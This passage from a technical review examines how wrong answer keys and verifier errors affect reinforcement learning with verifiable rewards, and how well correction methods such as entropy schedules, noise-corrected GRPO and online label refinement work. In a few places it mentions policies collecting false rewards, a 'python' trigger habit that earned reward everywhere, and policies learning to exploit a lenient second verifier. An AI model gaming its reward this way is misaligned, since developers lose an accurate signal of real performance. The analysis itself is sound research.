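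Filtering removed 16.4% of the items and left 12,769. The last manual sample contained no errors, which puts the judge's true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The first sample of 20 was probably unlucky, because if 16.4% of the keys were actually right, a sample that size would contain eight or more right keys only about 1% of the time.

A mistake by GPT-5 Pro matters less when Zhu and Kang are collecting wrong keys than it would in an ordinary correctness check. If it lists a wrong answer that happens to match a wrong key, they lose that key from their collection, but the remaining keys are still wrong. A developer cleaning a training set wants to keep the correct keys, and the same mistake would leave a wrong key in the data.

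After the clean-up, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained entirely on wrong keys than when trained on true keys, compared with a 5.0-point gap in Shao and colleagues' runs. Zhu and Kang attribute the earlier result mainly to right keys hidden among the wrong ones. But they also trained for 600 steps instead of 300, and the wrong-key run peaked at around step 200 before declining, so longer training may account for part of the wider gap. A run on the original set under the new settings would separate the two causes.

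Zhu and Kang also found that training with wrong answer keys did no better than rewarding any boxed answer. This weakens the suggestion by Shao and colleagues that models learn mathematics from wrong keys because the answers in them are often close to the right ones, since that closeness apparently added nothing useful beyond rewarding the format.

### How the loss grows with the share of wrong keys

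Zhu and Kang mixed correct and wrong keys in different proportions and tested the trained models on MATH-500 and on two years each of AIME and AMC, another US competition. The average score fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and by 9.8 points with 100%. They conclude that no share of wrong keys is safe.

The evidence for that conclusion is stronger when a large share of the answer keys is wrong than when a small share is. AIME has 30 questions a year, so if the five tests count equally, one question changes the average by about 0.7 points, and a loss of 1.5 points is little more than two AIME questions. The steady decline over the whole range is good evidence that wrong keys do harm, but this experiment can't establish exactly how much harm the first few per cent do.

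The harm was greater when a model could try each problem several times, as measured by pass@k, the share of problems it solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. With one attempt, the model trained only on wrong keys still scored slightly higher on average than the untrained model, but with more attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Training on true keys raised the score at every number of attempts. Training on wrong keys had apparently made the model repeat its preferred answers more often and produce fewer of the correct answers it had given only occasionally.

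The training reward didn't reflect this. It was 149% higher with wrong keys than with true ones, because the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes and were easy for it to match (a large $q$ in the earlier derivation). A quickly rising reward therefore doesn't show that the keys are right. The entropy of the model's responses, a measure of their variety, was 9% lower on average with wrong keys.

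When Zhu and Kang replaced every answer key with a random integer from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score, depending on the benchmark. This drop was unexpected because, under the earlier theory, a key that the model almost never matches should only waste computation. Xu and colleagues saw no such drop in their screenshot experiments, where models trained entirely on randomly moved boxes finished at or above their starting scores.

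The optimizer may explain the difference. When almost every group produces no gradient, the update comes entirely from the few accidental matches, and a lone match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.87. Adam largely ignores the overall size of the gradient, so it can turn these rare matches into steps of ordinary size. Xu and colleagues' screenshot runs also had a KL penalty, while Zhu and Kang's had none. In a collection with mostly good keys, updates from the good items would normally outweigh the accidental matches. Still, the result shows that a wrong key the policy rarely matches can do harm when nothing else supplies a signal.

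### Repairing a real dataset

Planted errors may differ from the ones people make, so Zhu and Kang also ran tests on BIRD, a collection of database questions. The model reads a question in English and writes a query in SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. It earns the reward if its query returns the same result as the stored query.

Zhu and Kang checked 600 randomly chosen training items by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%). One person proposed each correction, another checked it, and a third settled the two cases in which they disagreed. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. They tested the models on a separate part of BIRD in which a company had already corrected 161 of 498 items.

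All five models scored higher with the corrected data, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. They were large and came from several developers, so this is better evidence than another experiment on a small Qwen mathematics model. The test also had fewer errors than most, so the gain is unlikely to come from errors that the corrected data shared with the test.

The 62% is hard to compare with a share of wrong mathematics keys, because a faulty query can still return the right result on a particular database. For example, a query that fails to remove duplicates is harmless if the table has none. The share of items that gave wrong rewards may therefore have been lower than 62%, in which case each of those items did more harm than one would infer from the 62%.

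The experiment also tests correcting faulty items, whereas DeepVision's developers discarded suspect ones. If Zhu and Kang had discarded theirs, they would have kept 228 of the 600 items, and the models might have lost some of the benefit for lack of data. A strict filter is most attractive when plenty of good items remain. In a small collection with this many errors, correcting them by hand could be worth the work.

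### Results that point to tolerance

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported a much more reassuring result in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and, on a random share of the questions, rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 4.82% to 75.85% with clean rewards, and to 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions.

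By those numbers, the model kept 95% of its gain, but the low starting score inflates that figure. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model before training, using a different prompt, and from that baseline the noisy run kept about 89% of the gain. Memorization could also have helped, since Wu and colleagues found that this model completes 21.2% of MATH-500 problems word for word from the first 60% of the text. Even so, a loss of under 4 points is small for so many questions with reversed rewards.

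Not every model tolerated these errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions. The collapse is hard to attribute to the rewards alone, because the Qwen model withstood a higher share of reversals.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* used programming problems, where the policy's code has to pass several unit tests. The reference solutions passed all the tests, so the errors were ones the experimenters had planted. They varied whether an error affected one rollout or the whole group, and one test or all of them. Reversing the results for up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, as described in the section on theory.

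These planted errors do not include persistent ones, such as a wrong answer key or a test that accepts the same faulty program every time. Gupta and Joshi report less reassuring results when a real model served as the verifier. The best validation reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

Persistent errors are not always harmful, however. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of unit tests that let some wrong programs pass. These faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20 points. The policy evidently passed some faulty tests without learning behavior that made its other programs worse.

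### Whether the type of error explains the disagreement

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible because the studies used different types of error. They say the studies that found tolerance used random flips, which mostly slow learning, while Zhu and Kang used wrong keys that follow the model's own mistakes, which gradually reduce accuracy.

The distinction is useful, but the percentages in the two groups of studies measure different things. Reversing the geometry item would reward 54, 63 and an unfinished response alike, while storing 54 as the key rewards only 54. If a share $r$ of questions is reversed, the pooled $J$ is $1-2r$, whereas with a share $s$ of wrong keys it is $1-s(1+q)$. The table gives the main results in terms of $J$ so that they can be compared.

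| Error | Model | Pooled $J$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of questions reversed | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | Collapse |
| 40% of questions reversed | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 3.8 points below clean training on MATH-500 |
| 50% of questions reversed | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | No learning |
| 50% model-aligned wrong keys | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 to 0.5 | About 3 points below clean training on MATH-500 |
| 100% model-aligned wrong keys | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1 to 0 | 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500 |

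The second and fourth rows show similar losses, although one result is usually read as tolerance and the other as destruction. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a loss of 3 or 4 points is large. At 50%, reversed questions did more harm than wrong keys, so these results don't show that random flips are milder than wrong keys. The comparison is rough because the models and training algorithms differed.

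Neither the type of error nor $J$ explains the first and last rows. Llama collapsed at a $J$ of 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. When every key is wrong, $J$ is at most zero and accuracy should not improve, yet the Qwen mathematics model scored slightly above its starting point on a single attempt. Habits from earlier training probably caused this gain. Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that a strong prior can override the analysis from $J$. Of the 46 studies they surveyed that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance may be a property of Qwen more than of RLVR.

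Their classification also puts model-aligned wrong keys among the errors that a policy cannot exploit. The 149% higher reward in Zhu and Kang's experiment is hard to reconcile with this. The policy learned to collect the false rewards, but it had to learn a separate wrong answer for each problem, whereas with the "python" trigger described earlier, one habit earned the reward on every problem. More accurately, a model-aligned key is exploitable on its own problem, and the damage spreads if many keys share the same mistake. Yang and colleagues' distinction between keys that the policy can and cannot produce fits these results better.

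A more direct test would train one model on one set of problems with reversed questions, random wrong keys and model-aligned wrong keys, each at 10%, 20% and 50%. Zhu and Kang came closest, but they compared random and model-aligned keys only when every key was wrong. In that case, the random keys did more harm. The earlier theory predicts that model-aligned wrong keys do more harm when most keys are right, but nobody has yet tested this on these problems.

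### What carries over to image questions

A wrong key affects the advantages in the same way whether or not the question includes an image. The losses from model-aligned keys are especially relevant to image datasets whose keys came from a model or whose developers selected items by pass rate.

The random-reward results also show that "share of the gain kept", the measure used for the image experiments above, can understate the harm from wrong answer keys. On MATH-500, random rewards produced 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained, so at most 7.7 points depended on the rewards being right. A run that kept 90% of the total gain would have lost 2.9 points, which is 38% of the part that correct keys could affect. The measure may also understate the harm in DeepVision, where the unverified run kept 60% of the mathematics gain. If random rewards alone would have added 2 points to that model's score, the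 rejected items removed 63% of the remaining gain, compared with 40% of the total. A random-reward run from the same starting model would provide the missing baseline.

For screenshots, Xu and colleagues' runs with every box in the wrong place provide such a baseline. Three of their four models finished within a point of where they started, so nearly all of their gain depended on correct labels, and their tolerance of 20% noise did not come from gains that occur whatever the labels. Their text-only run looks more like Shao and colleagues' results. A general Qwen model kept 76% of its gain on grade-school word problems when every answer key was wrong. This seemed odd beside the image results, but it is a familiar pattern for Qwen models on text mathematics.

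A noise tolerance measured on one model is unlikely to hold for another. Gupta and Joshi mention only one related result on multimodal models, that these models differ widely in how much label corruption they withstand. Llama's collapse in the text experiments is also a reason to expect such differences among image models. A developer who relies on another team's tolerance result should at least repeat the test on their own model.

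Benchmarks for the trained task may also miss some of the harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a small Llama model whose score on ARC-C, a test of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with uncorrected reward noise. In image models, the ability to find evidence in a picture is likely to decline, as it did in Ye and colleagues' long runs.

Image filtering can have the same problem as Shao and colleagues' data, where some of the answer keys treated as wrong were right. If some of the items that Gemini rejected from DeepVision were sound, then fewer than 18% of the items in the unverified run were defective, and each defective item did more harm than the 18% figure implies.

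Text-only experiments have no equivalent of a blank or mismatched image. A wrong answer key in a text problem can teach a policy a wrong answer, but it can't teach the policy to ignore images. The gray-canvas runs and the paired pictures are therefore more relevant to image defects than any result on MATH-500.

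## Tests of training methods meant to tolerate bad data

Developers could skip the strict check if the training method itself kept bad items from doing harm. Several methods are designed to do this, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from text-only training. The exception is the method that Xu and colleagues tested alongside ordinary GRPO in their experiments with moved boxes and wrong pet breeds.

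### Varied responses first, confident ones later

Xu and colleagues control how varied the policy's responses are over the course of training. They measure variety by the entropy of the next word. If two words are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69, and if one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, it is 0.33. They average this over all the words in all the rollouts to get $\bar H$, and subtract a multiple of it from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

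$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda\,\bar H$$

In a run of 1,000 steps, $\lambda$ is +0.01 up to step 800, which favours varied responses, and −0.01 from then on, which favours confident ones. Variety early in training makes mixed groups more likely and stops the policy from settling too soon on a wrong label. The sign changes for the last 200 steps because a policy that never stops exploring can't concentrate on the best answers it has found. With half the labels wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 80.2 on ScreenSpot with this schedule and 76.8 with the two stages reversed.

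The exact switching point is less certain. Switching at step 500, 700 or 900 gave scores between 79.0 and 79.8, all within the standard error of the score for step 800. Xu and colleagues also appear to have compared these settings on the same 500 test questions used for their main results.

The table shows how many points the schedule added to or took from ordinary GRPO on ScreenSpot.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 50% wrong | 100% wrong |
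|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +0.4 | −5.6 | −7.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +2.6 | +2.6 | +8.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +1.4 | +0.6 | +4.0 | +4.8 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | +3.0 | +6.6 | +2.4 | +1.0 |

With half the labels wrong, the schedule raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 76.2 to 80.2 but lowered Qwen2-VL-2B from 32.8 to 25.2. Xu and colleagues explain that early exploration can strengthen wrong behaviour in a weak model before it samples a right response. This is plausible, since Qwen2-VL-2B started at 11.2%. But the schedule did not harm Qwen2-VL-2B when all the labels were right, which suggests that the harm comes from combining a weak model with wrong labels. More scattered clicks are also more likely to land in a misplaced box by accident.

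Some of the schedule's benefit is unrelated to label noise. Three of the models also improved by 1.4 to 3.0 points on clean labels, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B finished 5.2 points above its starting score when every label was wrong. Those labels held no information about where to click, so the schedule must have improved the model's use of skills it already had. On other tasks with half the labels wrong, the schedule barely changed the pet score (68.5 to 68.4) or the MMBench-GUI L2 score (53.6 to 53.8). It raised the object detection score from 15.94 to 19.47, but encouraging variety for the whole run also raised that score.

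### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Another approach is to correct for how often the verifier errs. Cai, Wang and colleagues developed two such corrections, called backward and forward, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025).

The backward correction follows from the formula for the expected reward in the section on theory, $\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FP} + J\,r^*$. Subtracting $\mathrm{FP}$ and dividing by $J$ gives a corrected reward whose average is the true one:

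$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FP}}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r^*] = r^*$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7. An accepted response then gets a reward of about 1.29 instead of 1, and a rejected one gets −0.14 instead of 0. A correct response is accepted 80% of the time, so its reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. A wrong response averages 0. When $J$ is small, the corrected rewards vary widely. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, each response gets either +6 or −4, and only the average over many responses is informative.

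The forward correction reweights each response in the update using only the false-negative rate. One simple choice is to give each accepted response the weight $\mathrm{FN}$ and each rejected one $\mathrm{FN}-1$, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A right response then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, or zero, and a wrong one has an average weight of $-J$. Making wrong responses less likely makes right ones more likely, because the probabilities must sum to 1. The average update therefore points in the same direction as it would with perfect rewards.

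Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based verifier rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. They report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier wrongly rejected answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

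### Noise-corrected GRPO

The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so ordinary GRPO cancels it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* offers two ways around this. One is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. The square of this estimate is

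$$Z = \operatorname{Var}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\mathrm{FN}(1-\mathrm{FN}) + (1-\bar r)\,\mathrm{FP}(1-\mathrm{FP})}{J^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean corrected reward. The fraction is the extra variance that the verifier's errors add.

The experiments use one pair of error rates for the whole collection. Under Dr. GRPO, the correction then multiplies every advantage by the same number, $1/J$. Adam's updates don't depend on the overall size of the gradient, so the main effect is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. This counteracts a real problem, since the penalty holds the policy closer to its starting point when there is noise. But a developer could get much the same effect by lowering the penalty, without knowing any error rates.

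This may also explain why a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored higher on GSM8K with corrected noisy rewards (71.0) than with clean rewards (65.7). The noisy rewards had 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, and without the correction the model scored 59.8. *Noise-corrected GRPO* suggests that the correction acts as regularisation. A run with clean rewards and a weaker penalty would test the simpler explanation.

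In more realistic tests, a reward model graded the answers. Its error rates were measured on a fifth of the training problems, with half of the right answers altered to make them wrong. Under Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 in programming. The table shows the GSM8K scores of Qwen3-0.6B under ordinary GRPO with two reward models.

| Reward model | No correction | Corrected rewards, usual standard deviation | Corrected rewards, estimated clean standard deviation |
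|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |

*Noise-corrected GRPO* cites the drop to 72.82 as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary. But by the paper's own algebra, the first two columns describe the same training method, because dividing by the usual standard deviation cancels the correction. The 3.65-point difference is therefore probably due to chance, and it is larger than either gain in the last column.

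Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether a response is right, and that $J$ is positive. The calibration also assumes the stored keys are correct, so it can measure a reward model's mistakes but not mistakes in the keys.

### Five algorithms with half the keys wrong

Zhu and Kang put the forward correction and four other variants of GRPO to a harder test in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half of its keys replaced by the model's own wrong answers. Besides the forward correction, they tried:

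- Dr. GRPO;
- DAPO, which discards groups with identical rewards and lets the probabilities of words rise further than they can fall in one update;
- TIS, which adds a correction for small differences between the program that samples responses and the one that trains on them;
- SAPO, which makes the limits on each update adaptive.

All five methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained with clean answer keys. None beat ordinary GRPO trained with the same wrong keys by more than 2 points on every benchmark. Giving the model several attempts at each problem did not reveal any benefit either.

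Four of these variants were not designed to handle wrong answer keys, so their failure is not very surprising. The forward correction was designed for false rewards, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate. It still failed, because a wrong answer key produces errors that depend on the question.

With half the keys wrong, the false-negative rate over the whole collection is 0.5, so the weights above become +0.5 for a match and −0.5 for anything else. On the geometry item with the key 54, they still reward 54 and penalise 126. Right answers have an average weight of zero across the collection, as derived, but that average combines +0.5 on every item with a correct key and −0.5 on every item with a wrong key.

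Separate error rates for each item would not solve the problem. With the key 54, the false-negative rate is 1, the false-positive rate is about 0.5, and $J$ is −0.5. The backward formula then turns a reward of 1 into −1 and a reward of 0 into +1. The right answer, 126, now gets a positive reward, but so does the wrong answer 63. To use these rates, the developer would have to know that the key was wrong, and could then remove the item instead.

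Zhu and Kang did not test noise-corrected GRPO, but the same argument applies. The correction multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it can't change which answers training reinforces. But it can make a bad item more influential. With the error rates in the earlier example, the only matching answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +4.9 instead of +2.65.

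The forward correction also failed on the BIRD database questions, where models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data. This comparison is less fair to the method because Zhu and Kang set the noise rate to 62%, the share of items they had corrected, which probably overstates the share of false rewards.

### Replacing keys during training

A method that changes the keys themselves can, in principle, reverse the reward on a bad item. Yang and colleagues designed one called Online Label Refinement. It relies on the effect described in the section on theory, that learning from sound items can also make the right answers to mislabelled items more common. For each item, it works as follows:

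1. On every pass through the data, the program records the most common answer among eight rollouts, and that answer's share of the rollouts.
2. After about five passes, it fits a straight line to the recorded shares.
3. It uses the current most common answer as the key if the line rises by more than 0.05 per pass and the same answer has also been the most common one historically.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the stored key. It repeats the decision on each later pass.

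Suppose the answer key for the geometry item is 54, but 126 is the most common answer on each of five passes, given by 3, 4, 4, 5 and then 6 of the eight rollouts. Its share rises by about 0.09 per pass, so 126 replaces 54 as the key.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 800 text-only mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 24.8 on six benchmarks before training. Their inactive keys are strings the model is unlikely to produce, and their active keys are wrong answers it has just given.

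| Share of wrong keys | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active, plain GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Under plain GRPO, active keys did more harm than inactive ones at every error rate, as the theory predicts. With 10% wrong keys, the gap was 6.3 points. This result is especially relevant because real collections are more likely to have error rates near 10% than near 50%.

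Refinement helped in all ten comparisons. With half the keys wrong and active, more than 90% of the answers it adopted were right. It also did better than training on the most common answer to every item instead of the stored key, which gave 36.9. Keeping only the items with the smallest loss, a standard technique from supervised learning, did far worse and ended at 18.1. In RLVR, a small loss often means only that every rollout got the same reward.

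However, the size of the benefit is doubtful because it depends heavily on one setting. With half the keys wrong and active, a slope threshold of 0.05 gave the 41.9 in the table, but five other thresholds between 0 and 0.2 gave 35.4 to 37.4, at most 1.9 points above plain GRPO. The 41.9 could therefore be due to chance. The gains were also smaller on Qwen3-8B-Base, at 1.2 points with active keys and 0.3 with inactive ones. Yang and colleagues report no run with clean keys, so it is unclear how much of the loss from wrong keys the method recovers.

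A fixed wrong key may also be harder to correct than the active keys in this experiment, which changed with the model's answers. If the key is always 54, training makes 54 more common on every pass, and the method treats an answer's rising share as a sign that it is right.

The method adds negligible computation, but it needs several passes over the same items to build the history that refinement uses. The DeepVision and Vero runs made about one pass each, so they would not have produced that history.

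### Repair instead of removal

Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking the answer keys was the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers. Before training, developers can remove the faulty items they find, as in DeepVision, or correct them, as Zhu and Kang did for a small set of database questions. The choice depends partly on how many sound items would remain if the faulty ones were removed.

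Repairing answers with a stronger model resembles label refinement, except that the new answer comes from outside the policy. This helps when the policy's most common answer is wrong, unless the stronger model makes the same mistake. Nobody appears to have compared training an image model on repaired answer keys with training it on the same collection after removing the suspect items, so there is no direct evidence about which works better.

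If the answer key is right and the verifier rejects an answer because of its unusual format, the item needs no repair. *TinyV* (2025) shows a school mathematics problem on which two rule-based verifiers, including Math-Verify, reject an answer equivalent to the key. It adds a small language model that rechecks an answer only when the rules reject it. Gupta and Joshi report that this second verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step 6% longer.

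They also note that the second verifier's false-positive rate is unreported. Each wrong answer it accepts undoes part of the benefit. Suppose the rules reject 20% of right answers and accept no wrong ones, so that $J$ is 0.8. If the second verifier accepts 90% of those rejected right answers and 5% of wrong ones, $J$ rises to 0.93. If it accepts 25% of wrong ones instead, $J$ falls to 0.73, and the policy may also learn to exploit the second verifier.

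A second verifier cannot correct a wrong answer key. If the key is 54 and the policy answers 126, a good verifier will also find a mismatch, even if 126 is correct.

### Requirements and costs

| Method | Information required | Cost | Defect addressed | Tests on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage entropy schedule | None about the errors | Little computation, but settings to tune | Random wrong labels | Yes, with mixed results |
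| Backward correction and noise-corrected GRPO | Both error rates | A set of responses known to be right or wrong | Verifier errors unrelated to the question | None found |
| Forward correction | False-negative rate | Rechecks of about 10% of rejections | Mainly rejected right answers | None found |
| Online Label Refinement | The policy's past answers to each item | Several passes through the data | Wrong keys, if the right answer becomes the most common | None found |
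| Second verifier, as in TinyV | The key and the rejected answer | 6% more time per step | Right answers in an unexpected format | None found |
| Correcting keys before training | An independent solution to each suspect item | Work by people or a strong model | Wrong keys | On video, where the questions changed too |

For image collections, better verification is the most promising of these approaches, since Vero's specialised scoring rules brought large gains on some answer types. The case for tolerating wrong answer keys is weaker, because only the entropy schedule has image results, and its tests used random labels rather than the model-aligned ones that are likely to survive a pass-rate filter.

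None of the methods restores a missing or mismatched picture. If a sales chart is blank, an error-rate correction has no right answer to recover, and making responses more varied only produces a wider range of guesses. Refinement could make a mismatched item look correct. The earlier item pairs a question about a square with a picture of a rectangle. Rollouts that ignore the picture match the key, so their answer becomes more common on each pass and the method confirms it. A developer who wants the policy to learn from the picture has to find the right picture or remove the item.
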